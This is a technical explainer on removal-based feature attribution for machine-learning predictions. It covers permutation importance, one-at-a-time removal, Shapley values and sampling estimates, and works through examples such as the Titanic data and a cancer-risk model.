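# Explaining predictions by removing or perturbing inputs: why it works on small tables and fails to scale to images and text

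## What it means to explain a prediction by removing an input

Removal-based explanation methods identify which parts of an input led a machine-learning model to a particular prediction. An analyst removes or changes part of the input, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If a bank's model rejects a loan application but accepts it once the entry for existing debts is removed, that entry mattered. Most of these methods only require running the model, so they work on both small decision trees and large neural networks. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Feature importance explanations*, a university lecture, compare the procedure to covering parts of a medical scan and seeing whether a doctor's diagnosis changes, as it should when the covered region is important.

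Researchers worked out the idea between 2008 and 2014, mostly on tables with a few dozen columns, where it takes little computation and the results are easy to read. They have since applied it to photographs, documents and long prompts for language models, where it takes more computation and the results are harder to read and to trust.

A trained model is a function f that takes a list of input values and returns a number, such as the probability that a tumour will come back. Each input variable is called a feature (older papers write "attribute"). With d features, the prediction for one case is f(x₁, …, x_d). We can explain that prediction by giving each feature an attribution score, which measures how much the feature raised the output (a positive score) or lowered it (a negative score).

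*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with a passenger on the Titanic, described by three features: ticket class, age group and sex. A simple statistical model gave this passenger, an adult woman in third class who did survive, a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. The explanation, which readers need no training to understand, attributes the whole increase to her sex. Her third-class ticket lowered the estimate, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

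### One prediction or a whole dataset

The Titanic scores explain the prediction for one passenger, so they are a local explanation. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a whole dataset, usually by ranking the features. The best-known ranking method is permutation importance. According to *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici published a version for any model in 2019.

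The analyst runs the model on cases with known answers and computes its average loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Then the analyst shuffles one column of the table, such as age, and runs the model again. Each patient now has some other patient's age, while the other columns stay the same.

importance of feature i = (average loss with column i shuffled) − (average loss on the original table)

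After that the column goes back in order and the next one takes its turn.

Such a ranking can be accurate for the dataset as a whole but useless for explaining a single case. A column that records a rare allergy barely changes the average loss, since most patients have the same entry before and after the shuffle, yet it may determine the prediction for the few who have the allergy. The gap between the two kinds of explanation is very wide for documents. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, studied a model that flags web pages with adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. They ranked the vocabulary by the weight the model gave each word and found that a list of the top words had to include more than 2,000 before it contained the reasons for the decisions on even half of the pages.

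### The model or the world

An attribution score describes the model, whether or not the model is right. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a support-vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on an artificial table whose features had nothing to do with the answers. The classifier found patterns in the noise anyway, and the attribution scores showed them. The two researchers thought the method was working as intended, since its purpose was to reveal what a model had learned, correct or not. They also explained a neural network's prediction for the same woman on the Titanic. The network gave her a lower chance of survival because her third-class ticket reduced its prediction much more.

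Martens and Provost also distinguish explaining how the world works from explaining how the model works, and add that explaining the model helps explain the world when the model reflects reality. For example, their classifier treated the word "welcome" as a sign of adult content. Adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, so what first looked like an error made sense.

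Interpreting these scores causally requires more caution, because deleting the number of diseased lymph nodes from a patient's record does not change the nodes themselves. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that most attribution methods measure associations, and that the scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Studies rarely state those assumptions, and the data satisfy them even less often.

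### Three choices behind every method

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of explanation methods that seemed to have little in common. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 of them work by removing features and that three independent choices define each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it tracks, and how it summarises the resulting changes.

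Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to choose how to simulate its absence, usually by replacing its value. The simplest replacement is zero. Other methods use grey pixels, an average, content from a generative model, or random draws from the data. These draws can ignore the remaining features (marginal replacement) or be consistent with them (conditional replacement). A few methods instead train a separate model without the feature. Under a formal condition set by Covert and colleagues, a feature is truly removed only if the output no longer depends on the value it had. Blurring part of a photograph fails this condition because a large shape, such as a mountain, remains visible.

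The model behaviour is the output the analyst measures, usually the predicted probability for one case. It can also be the loss for that case, which requires the true answer, or the average loss over a dataset, which makes the explanation global.

After those two choices, every subset of features still has its own output, and there are too many to read, so the method must summarize them. It may remove each feature alone while the others stay (one-at-a-time removal), add each feature alone to an otherwise empty input, average over all combinations as the Shapley value does, or report a small set of decisive features instead of scores. Permutation importance combines marginal replacement, dataset loss and one-at-a-time removal.

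An invented example with two features shows how much hangs on each choice. Suppose a hospital's model predicts the risk, in percent, that a cancer will return:

risk = 5 + 4n + 5s + 2ns

Here n is the number of lymph nodes with cancer cells and s is the diameter of the tumour in centimetres. A patient with four such nodes and a 3 cm tumour gets a risk of 5 + 16 + 15 + 24 = 60. The average patient in the hospital's records has one affected node and a 2 cm tumour. Patients with 3 cm tumours have two affected nodes on average, and patients with four affected nodes have, on average, a 3 cm tumour. One-at-a-time removal then gives these scores:

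| Replacement value | Risk without node count | Score of node count | Risk without tumour size | Score of tumour size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20 | 40 | 21 | 39 |
| Average of all patients (marginal) | 30 | 30 | 47 | 13 |
| Average of patients who share the other feature (conditional) | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 |

The two features look equally important when the removed one is set to zero, but tumour size gets no importance under conditional replacement, because 3 cm is what one would expect for a patient with four affected nodes. Setting tumour size to zero also creates a patient with four cancerous nodes and a tumour of no size, a combination unlikely to appear in the training data.

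If we still use the average of all patients as the replacement but measure the change in the loss instead of the prediction, the score depends on whether the cancer returned. If it did not, the squared error of the prediction is 0.60² = 0.36 with the node count and 0.30² = 0.09 without it. The node count therefore scores +30 points as a contribution to the prediction and −0.27 as a contribution to its accuracy. If the cancer had returned, the errors would have been 0.16 and 0.49, and the accuracy score would have been +0.33.

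The choice of summary also changes the explanation. Removing one feature at a time gives scores of 30 and 13, which add up to 43, but replacing both features lowers the risk by 37, from 60 to 23. Starting from the average patient and adding each feature alone gives 24 and 7, which add up to 31. The sums differ from 37 because the term 2ns is an interaction, meaning that the two features together have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of this effect, for a model of this form, as the interaction coefficient multiplied by both features' distances from their replacement values, here 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. One-at-a-time removal counts those 6 points in both scores, and adding features alone counts them in neither. The Shapley value splits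 them equally, giving scores of 27 and 10, which add up to 37. If the hospital treats everyone above 40%, a method that looks for a decisive set would report the node count without a score, because replacing it takes the patient below the threshold and replacing the tumour size does not.

All of these results are arithmetically correct, so an attribution score means little unless the reader knows the choices behind it. Later frameworks divide these choices differently, but none eliminates them. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) divides them into the behaviour, a way of splitting the function into parts, and a set of weights. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations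 of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order of features, and 0 would mean no relation.

### Small inputs and large ones

The dimension of an input is its number of features. Martens and Provost give a median dimension of 18.5 for the tables in the UCI repository, a public collection long used to test machine-learning methods. Their own web-page data had 73,730 features, one for each word in the vocabulary.

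| Input | Number of features | What one feature is |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic passenger | 3 | class, age group or sex |
| Typical UCI benchmark table (median) | 18.5 | a column |
| Heart-rhythm record | 279 | mostly a measurement from an electrocardiogram |
| Image of 224 × 224 pixels | 50,176 | a pixel |
| Web page | 73,730 | a word in the vocabulary |

"Low-dimensional" here means a handful to a few dozen features, and "high-dimensional" means thousands or more. The image, at a size common for image classifiers, has about 2,700 times as many features as the median table. A single web page uses only a fraction of the vocabulary, but Martens and Provost still allow for thousands of non-zero scores for one page. The heart-rhythm table lies in between, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko already considered their method less suitable for models with several hundred features. They thought making even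 a hundred scores comprehensible was a separate problem.

Size is only part of the difference. The heart-rhythm table, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Arrhythmia* (1997), describes 452 patients. It contains measurements that people chose to make on electrocardiograms, which are traces of voltage over time, but not the traces themselves. Fifteen features cover the patient and the recording as a whole, such as age, heart rate and QRS duration (the length of the electrical signal that makes the heart's main chambers contract). Each of the twelve channels adds twelve features on the widths and shapes of its waves and ten on their heights and areas. People selected or computed these engineered features because each means something by itself, so a cardiologist who sees a high score next to "QRS duration" knows what it refers to.

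Removal is harder to use on images and text than on tables like this one, for four reasons. A single pixel or word often means little without its neighbours, and the same is true of its score. The number of model runs also grows with the number of features. For d features, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts d subsets for one-at-a-time removal and 2ᵈ for an exact Shapley value. The altered inputs can be unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, an analyst may replace a word with a mask symbol, which was absent from the training data of many language models, according to *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026). Finally, the scores are hard to check because a common test also removes features, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the replacement value used in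 that test affects which attribution method ranks best.

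## Removing one feature at a time

In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, published *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*. Their method scores each feature of a single case by removing that feature alone, and it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. Robnik-Šikonja later named it EXPLAIN and released it as software for the statistical language R, which Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, describes. For a case x and a feature Aᵢ, the score is

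score of Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x without Aᵢ)

where f(x) is the predicted probability of one class, usually the class that the model predicts. The method assumes that a feature with a score near zero played little part.

### Simulating an unknown value

The first term takes one model run. The second requires simulating the feature's absence. Some models accept a blank, but each type fills the blank in its own way, which would make the scores of two models hard to compare. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko instead run the model with each possible value of the feature and average the predictions, weighting each one by how common the value is in the training data:

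f(x without Aᵢ) ≈ Σₛ p(Aᵢ = aₛ) × f(x with Aᵢ set to aₛ)

Suppose a hospital's model uses the grade of a tumour, which can be 1, 2 or 3. For one patient, it predicts a 20% risk of recurrence if the grade is set to 1, 40% for grade 2 and 80% for grade 3, with all her other entries unchanged. Half of the patients in the records have grade 1, 30% have grade 2 and 20% have grade 3. The prediction without the grade is the weighted average 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 38%. Her tumour is grade 3, so the grade gets a score of 80 − 38 = 42 percentage points. The method averages the predictions rather than the grades because the average grade, 1.7, is not one a tumour can have.

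The formula has an approximation sign because it uses marginal replacement, while the exact expected prediction requires conditional replacement. If 10% of otherwise similar patients had grade 1, 30% grade 2 and 60% grade 3, the prediction without the grade would be 62% and the score only 18 points. But these conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because, with a dozen features, the records may contain no other patient who matches her on all the remaining ones. The overall frequencies only require counting one column. The two methods give the same result when the features are independent of each other. Otherwise, marginal replacement gives some weight to combinations that hardly ever occur.

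A numeric feature has too many possible values to try them all, so the method divides its range into intervals, a step called discretisation. It then sets the feature to the midpoint of each interval in turn and weights each prediction by the share of cases in that interval. If the diameter of a tumour is divided into intervals of 0–2, 2–4 and 4–6 cm, the model runs with 1, 3 and 5 cm. The choice of intervals can affect the result. If the model's output jumps at 3.5 cm, for example, the 3 cm midpoint represents only the part of the middle interval below the jump.

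### Three scales for the difference

Subtracting probabilities is the simplest way to compare the two predictions. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko also considered two logarithmic scales, both measured in bits. Writing p for the prediction with the feature and q for the prediction without it, the three scales are:

- probability difference = p − q
- information difference = log₂ p − log₂ q
- weight of evidence = log₂ (p / (1 − p)) − log₂ (q / (1 − q))

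The odds of the class are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The weight of evidence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote a book on the subject in 1950. One bit of evidence doubles the odds.

| Prediction without the feature | Prediction with it | Probability difference | Information difference | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
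| 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 3.46 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.09 | 3.32 | 3.46 |

The probability rises by nine percentage points in all three rows. The information difference is large only in the last row, where the probability grows tenfold. The weight of evidence is equally large in the last two rows, because it treats both classes alike and going from 90% to 99% for one class is the same as going from 10% to 1% for the other. With two classes, a feature's weight of evidence for one is therefore exactly the negative of its weight of evidence for the other. The choice of scale can also change which of two features ranks first, when the predictions without each of them lie on different sides of p.

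Both logarithmic scales are undefined at a probability of 0, and the weight of evidence is also undefined at 1. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko prevent this with the Laplace correction, which replaces a probability p with (pN + 1) / (N + n), where N is the number of training cases and n is the number of classes. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary case of each class to the data.

### The Titanic by hand

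Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko illustrated their method on the Titanic data, a table of 2,201 people with their ticket class (first, second, third or crew), age group and sex. The table is small enough to do the arithmetic by hand. The simplest model estimates a person's chance of survival as the share of survivors among people with the same three entries. Of the 165 adult women in third class, 76 survived, so the model gives such a woman a 46% chance of survival.

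To remove her sex, we also need the prediction for an adult man in third class, which is 16%. Weighting the two predictions by the share of men (79%) and women (21%) on board gives an average of 23%, so being female scores +23 points. To remove her ticket class, we average the survival rates of adult women in first class (97%), second class (86%), third class (46%) and the crew (87%). Weighted by the size of each class, the average is 75%, so travelling in third class scores −29 points. Her age group scores almost zero, because girls in third class survived at nearly the same rate, 45%.

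A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent of each other within each class, gives the same woman a 65% chance when trained on the same counts. Its scores are quite different:

| Feature value | Survival rates (bits) | Naive Bayes (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +1.55 | +2.40 |
| Third class | −1.83 | −0.33 |
| Adult | 0.00 | −0.05 |

Being in third class reduced women's chances of survival far more than men's, since most women in the other classes survived. The table of survival rates contains this interaction, but naive Bayes cannot represent it and lowers the predicted odds of survival by the same moderate factor for both sexes.

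The weights can fall on cases that don't occur in the data. The crew made up 40% of the people on board, so removing a boy's ticket class puts 40% of the weight on a child crew member, and the data contain none. Naive Bayes still returns a probability for this case, but the table of survival rates has no entry for it.

Explaining the prediction for one passenger takes six model runs: one for the original entries, three for the other ticket classes, and one each for the other age group and the other sex. In general, the number is 1 + Σᵢ (mᵢ − 1), where mᵢ is the number of values or intervals of feature i. A table with 20 features and ten values each needs 181 runs per case, and one with 40 such features needs 361. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of features, which made the method practical on an ordinary computer in 2008.

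The same scores can also describe the model as a whole. Robnik-Šikonja adds up the positive and negative scores of each feature value separately over many cases. Otherwise, a value that strongly supports a class in half the cases and opposes it equally strongly in the rest would have a total of zero and look irrelevant.

### A rule with four features

An artificial rule from the 2008 paper shows where the method works and where it fails. Four features A₁ to A₄ each take the value 0 or 1, and the class is

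C = A₁ ∧ (A₂ ≡ A₃)

which means that C is 1 if A₁ is 1 and A₂ equals A₃, and 0 otherwise. A₄ has no influence. Assume that all 16 combinations are equally common and that a model has learned the rule perfectly.

For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), the model predicts class 1 with probability 1. Setting A₁ to 0 changes the class, so the average probability of class 1 over both values of A₁ is 0.5. Changing either A₂ or A₃ makes A₂ and A₃ unequal, which changes the class, so the average is again 0.5. Changing A₄ leaves the probability at 1.

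Weight of evidence uses odds, which are infinite for a probability of 1. With 16 cases and two classes, the Laplace correction changes a probability of 1 to (16 + 1) / (16 + 2) = 17/18, with odds of 17, and leaves 0.5 at 9/18, with odds of 1. The first three features therefore each score log₂ 17 − log₂ 1 = 4.09, and A₄ scores 0. This is the desired explanation, since all three conditions were necessary. The value 4.09 means little by itself because it depends on the size of the table. The same perfect model trained on 1,000 cases would give each of the three features a score of log₂ 1001 = 9.97.

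For the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the class is 0. Setting A₁ to 1 leaves the class at 0 because A₂ and A₃ still differ. Making A₂ and A₃ equal also leaves it at 0 because A₁ is still 0. No single change alters the output, so every feature scores 0.

| Input | Class | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | A₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 4.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 4.09 | 4.09 | 0 |
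| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores in each row refer to the predicted class. In the second and third rows, the input fails one of the two conditions for class 1, and the method correctly attributes the prediction to the features involved. In the last row, the input fails both conditions, and either failure alone would have put it in class 0. The method gives the three features that determine the class the same score as the irrelevant one. This happens for four of the 16 inputs, even though the model is perfect. Someone who knew none of the features would give class 0 a probability of 75%, and seeing the full input would raise this to 100%, but the method credits no feature with the increase.

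Suppose a bank rejects an applicant for high debts and low income, when either would have been enough. Removing just one of these features leaves the decision unchanged, so under this method neither appears to matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the simpler example of "1 OR 1", where changing either value alone leaves the result true.

The opposite error occurs in the first row, where every score includes the interaction, as with the node count and tumour size earlier. On the probability scale, the three features score 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, but the prediction for class 1 rises by only 0.75, from an average of 0.25 to 1.

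### Two copies of the same feature

Tables often contain nearly the same information twice, such as a length in both centimetres and inches. The two copies' scores under one-at-a-time removal depend on how the model uses them. If a decision tree splits on only one copy, that copy gets the full score and the other gets zero. If a linear model gives each copy half the weight, each gets half the score when scores are measured on the scale of the model's output.

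When a table contains two copies of the same feature, naive Bayes treats them as separate pieces of evidence, so each gets the full weight of evidence. The explanation correctly reflects the model, which counts the same fact twice and becomes too confident as a result. The explanation is most misleading for a model that needs only one of the two copies to reach its decision. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so both score zero and the explanation omits what may be the most important fact in the table.

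### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most real data, so Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko built five artificial datasets in which they chose how the features produce the class. They trained five types of model on each: naive Bayes, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the class of the most similar training cases), a support-vector machine and a neural network.

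They measured how far each model's explanations were from the correct ones. They ignored the signs of the scores, scaled their sizes to add up to 1, and calculated the Euclidean distance to the list of correct shares. In a parity problem, for example, the class depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal 1. If three features determine the parity and a fourth is irrelevant, the correct shares are ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 0. In Robnik-Šikonja's worked example with a perfect model, removing any one of the three relevant features lowers the probability of the class from 1 to 0.5, so each of them scores 0.5, and the irrelevant feature scores 0. After scaling, these scores match the correct shares, so the distance is zero.

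On each of the five datasets, the model that fitted the data best also had the smallest distance. Robnik-Šikonja concludes that better models produce better explanations, because errors in the predicted probabilities carry over into the scores.

However, the distance depends on both how well the model learned the rule and how well the scores describe the model. Naive Bayes cannot learn parity, since each feature taken alone is equally common in both classes. It predicts about 50% for every case, and its scores are mostly noise. They are far from the correct explanation of the data but may describe the model accurately. The experiment therefore supports using the method to learn about the world through a good model, but is weaker evidence that the scores are faithful to a poor one. A good fit also does not guarantee a good explanation. For a quarter of its inputs, the perfect model of the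 rule with four features gets scores that are all zero, which cannot be scaled to add up to 1.

### The same idea in a telephone company

Lemaire, Féraud and Voisine, researchers in the French telecommunications industry, arrived at nearly the same method. *Contact Personalization Using a Score Understanding Method* (2008) applies it to a customer relationship management system that scores customers. Explaining a customer's score can help staff decide how to approach that customer. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found several differences between the French and Slovenian methods, but both compute a feature's contribution as the original prediction minus the average prediction when that feature varies.

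Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trace the French work to a 2002 method for neural networks by Féraud and Clérot, which changed one input within a chosen interval and measured the effect on groups of similar cases. Lemaire and Féraud applied a similar procedure to single cases in 2007. Baehrens and colleagues object that changing inputs one at a time cannot measure interactions between them. In the parity example, one-at-a-time removal does respond to the interaction, since all three features get a high score. But the scores would be the same if each feature had contributed 0.5 by itself, so the reader cannot tell that the features matter only in combination.

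For a model without interactions this limitation costs little. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, examined such a case. Naive Bayes multiplies one factor per feature, so its log-odds are a sum with one term per feature. Removing feature m from the sum leaves a weight of evidence of

log (p(xₘ | class 1) / p(xₘ | class 0))

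which does not depend on the other features at all. They also repeat a proof from the 2008 paper that averaging over the feature's values has exactly the same effect as deleting its factor. The proof treats the features as independent across the whole table, and the Titanic data do not meet that condition, since almost all of the crew were men. Deleting the factor for sex gives the woman in third class +2.52 bits instead of the +2.40 from averaging, and deleting the factor for ticket class gives −0.50 instead of −0.33.

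Lemaire and colleagues then derived the Shapley value on the log-odds scale, again for naive Bayes. Here, a feature's Shapley value is its weight of evidence minus its average weight of evidence over the whole dataset. The formula has no average over combinations of features, because a feature adds the same amount whichever others are present. For each case in ten public datasets, they ranked the features by Shapley value and by weight of evidence, then compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The mean correlation ranged from 0.82 on radar data to 1.00 on tic-tac-toe positions.

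They offer two possible reasons for the agreement but don't say how much each contributes. Their version of naive Bayes gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. This weight multiplies both scores and may determine most of the ranking. The subtracted averages may also be small or nearly the same for all features.

One-at-a-time removal reached perfect agreement on tic-tac-toe because the naive Bayes classifier had learned so little about the game. Winning depends on three marks in a row, an interaction that naive Bayes cannot represent. The classifier was right for 67% of the positions, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been right for 65%.

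### The shortcomings come out

Within months, *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2008) set out criteria and a testing environment for explanation methods that work with any model. Kononenko had helped design the Slovenian method, and he and Štrumbelj now tested it systematically, along with several variations. Their results confirmed some of its qualities and exposed several shortcomings, and they proposed a replacement based on interactions between features.

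In his 2018 description, Robnik-Šikonja accepts the main criticism of the method, that considering one feature at a time cannot detect certain dependencies, in particular alternatives joined by "or" and redundant features. His software still includes it alongside the newer method because it is simple and needs less computation. It remains a reasonable choice for a table whose features contribute more or less separately. If all the scores are near zero but the prediction is confident, there may be more than one sufficient reason for the prediction, which an analyst can check by removing two or more features together.

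## Removing every combination of features

In the "1 OR 1" example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, removing one input at a time gives each a score of zero, because either one is enough to make the result 1. If both values are hidden, three of the four possible combinations give 1, so the probability of that result falls from 100% to 75%. The two inputs together therefore raise the probability by 25 points, but an analyst sees this only by removing both.

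Removing pairs is not always enough, because three or more features can also substitute for each other. In *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (2009), Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja of the Ljubljana group therefore proposed examining every subset of the features, retraining the classifier on each one. A year later Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced the retraining with an average over the missing features, linked the scores to game theory and found a fast way to estimate them.

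### From subsets to scores

The method begins with a prediction difference for each subset S of the features:

Δ(S) = (average prediction when only the features in S keep their values) − (average prediction when no feature keeps its value)

The averages are taken over every combination of values that the other features can have, and the 2010 version weights each combination equally. Δ(S) is thus the change in the prediction from learning only the values in S.

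The next step splits these differences into interactions. The interaction I(S) is the part of Δ(S) that no smaller group of features accounts for:

I(S) = Δ(S) − (sum of I(W) over all smaller subsets W of S)

For a single feature, the interaction is simply its prediction difference. For 1 OR 1, the calculation is:

| Known inputs | Average prediction | Δ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
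| First only | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second only | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4 |

The pair's interaction is negative because the two inputs provide the same information, and adding their separate effects would count it twice.

Finally, Štrumbelj and Kononenko divide each interaction equally among its features, because the interaction would not exist without every one of them. Each input in the example gets its own 1/4 and half of the −1/4 interaction, so its score is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. The two scores add up to 1/4, the 25 points that the inputs contribute together.

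The same calculation fixes the worst case of the four-feature rule, C = A₁ ∧ (A₂ ≡ A₃). For the input (0, 0, 1, 0), either failed condition was enough to give class 0, so removing one feature at a time scored all four features at zero. The new method gives A₁ a score of 1/6, A₂ and A₃ 1/24 each, and the irrelevant A₄ 0. These scores add up to 1/4, the full rise in the probability of class 0 from 75% to 100%. A₁ scores higher because its value alone determines the class, while A₂ and A₃ have to be known together.

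### Why equal shares give the Shapley value

Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that these scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here, the members are the features, and Δ(S) is what the group S earns.

The first step of the proof is to write each interaction as a sum of Δ terms with alternating signs. For two features, I({1, 2}) = Δ({1, 2}) − Δ({1}) − Δ({2}). The next step is to find the total coefficient of each Δ in the score of feature i.

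Take a subset S of s features that does not include i, out of d features in total. The term Δ(S ∪ {i}) appears in the interaction of every set that contains S and i. Of the k = d − s − 1 remaining features, such a set may include any number a, which can happen in C(k, a) ways. Each of these sets has s + a + 1 members, so feature i receives a share of 1/(s + a + 1), and the sign alternates with a. The total is

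Σₐ (−1)ᵃ C(k, a) / (s + a + 1) = ∫₀¹ xˢ(1 − x)ᵏ dx = s! (d − s − 1)! / d!

The term Δ(S) gets the same total with a minus sign. Collecting the terms gives Shapley's formula:

score of i = Σ over all S without i of [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S)]

If the features arrive one at a time in a random order, the weight is the probability that exactly those in S arrive before i. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction when that feature arrives, over all orders. In 1 OR 1, whichever input arrives first raises the probability by 1/4, and the other adds nothing. Each input arrives first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is again 1/8.

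Shapley showed that only one way of dividing the earnings satisfies four conditions, or axioms. For explanations, they mean the following:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect on every subset of the others get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the prediction, whichever others are known, gets a score of zero.
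- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

One-at-a-time removal, with differences measured in probabilities, satisfies the last three axioms and fails only the first, efficiency. Its scores for 1 OR 1 add up to 0 instead of 1/4, and its scores for two features that reinforce each other add up to too much. Efficiency also makes scores easier to compare between cases and between models, because each set adds up to a known amount. The axioms determine how to divide Δ among the features, but not which values should replace missing features when computing it.

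### Two exponential costs

A set of d features has 2ᵈ subsets, because each feature is either included or left out. The formula uses every subset, and for an arbitrary model none can be skipped, because a feature might matter only in combination with one particular group of others. Four features have 16 subsets, 13 have 8,192, 20 have about a million, and the 279 features of the heart-rhythm table have about 10⁸⁴.

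Computing Δ(S) exactly also takes many model runs, because it is an average over all combinations of values of the missing features. If ten features with ten possible values each are missing, one exact Δ takes ten billion runs. The 2009 version avoids this average by retraining, but it still needs a new classifier for every subset, as well as the original training data. Its scores also depend on the learning algorithm as well as on the model that made the prediction.

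### The sampling algorithm

Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided both costs by estimating the average from random draws. To score feature i for a case x:

1. Choose a number of draws, m, and start with a total of zero.
2. Put the features in a random order.
3. Pick a random case y.
4. Build an input in which feature i and all features before it in the order have their values from x, and the rest have their values from y. Run the model on it to get v₁.
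5. Change feature i to its value from y and run the model again to get v₂.
6. Add v₁ − v₂ to the total, and go back to step 2 until there are m draws.
7. Divide the total by m.

The two inputs in each draw differ only in feature i, so each draw measures the effect of that feature against one random background. The hospital model from earlier, risk = 5 + 4n + 5s + 2ns, shows how this works. For the patient with four affected nodes and a 3 cm tumour, three draws for the node count might be:

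| Random order | Random patient | First input | v₁ | Second input | v₂ | v₁ − v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| size, nodes | 1 node, 2 cm | 4 nodes, 3 cm | 60 | 1 node, 3 cm | 30 | 30 |
| nodes, size | 0 nodes, 2 cm | 4 nodes, 2 cm | 47 | 0 nodes, 2 cm | 15 | 32 |
| nodes, size | 2 nodes, 4 cm | 4 nodes, 4 cm | 73 | 2 nodes, 4 cm | 49 | 24 |

The estimate after three draws is 86 / 3 = 28.7 points. In the first draw, tumour size comes before the node count, so it keeps the patient's own value of 3 cm. In the other two, it comes after the node count, so it takes the random patient's value.

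Castro, Gómez and Tejada had already estimated Shapley values by sampling orders, but their algorithm assumes that each Δ is quick to compute. Drawing the background case at random as well avoids computing the average inside Δ. Every pair of an order and a case is equally likely, and the mean of v₁ − v₂ over all pairs is the Shapley value, so the estimate has no systematic error, and its random error shrinks as m grows.

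### The figure of 65,000 draws

With many draws, the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution around the true score, with variance σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single draw. In a normal distribution, 99% of values lie within 2.576 standard deviations of the mean. An error below e with 99% confidence therefore requires

m = 2.576² × σ² / e²

Since predictions are probabilities, v₁ − v₂ lies between −1 and 1, and its variance is at most 1, which would occur if half the draws gave −1 and half gave 1. At that variance, the formula gives 6.64 / 0.0001, or about 66,000 draws per feature, for an error of 0.01. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the figure as approximately 65,000.

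The formula does not include the number of features, so a table with 279 columns needs no more draws per feature than one with four. The total number of draws still grows in proportion to the number of columns, and an error of 0.01 matters more when the prediction is divided among many features. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

Most models need fewer draws. The largest variance for any feature in the 2010 experiments was 0.44, on an artificial chessboard problem, so about 29,000 draws would be enough. For a table of breast cancer patients from the Institute of Oncology in Ljubljana, the largest variance was 0.16, which lowers the number to about 11,000.

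### Experiments on 23 datasets

Štrumbelj and Kononenko ran experiments on eight artificial datasets, the oncology table and 14 tables from the UCI repository. They trained eight types of model on each: a decision tree, naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support-vector machine, a neural network, a random forest and two boosted models, which combine many simple classifiers. They used half of each dataset for training and explained predictions for the other half.

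The artificial datasets had at most eight features, so the estimates could be compared with exact scores. About 1,000 draws per feature gave a reasonably small error, and with more than 10,000 all the estimates were very close to the exact scores. Models that had learned more needed more draws. On one artificial problem, naive Bayes was right 32% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common class, and a few draws were enough to explain its predictions because its output hardly varied.

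They then measured how long an ordinary laptop with a 2 GHz processor took to compute an explanation with an error below 0.01 at 99% confidence. Small tables took less than a second, and larger ones, with up to 38 features, usually took less than a minute. Boosted naive Bayes on a few tables and the neural network on a table of mushrooms took longer, because both models were slow to produce a single prediction.

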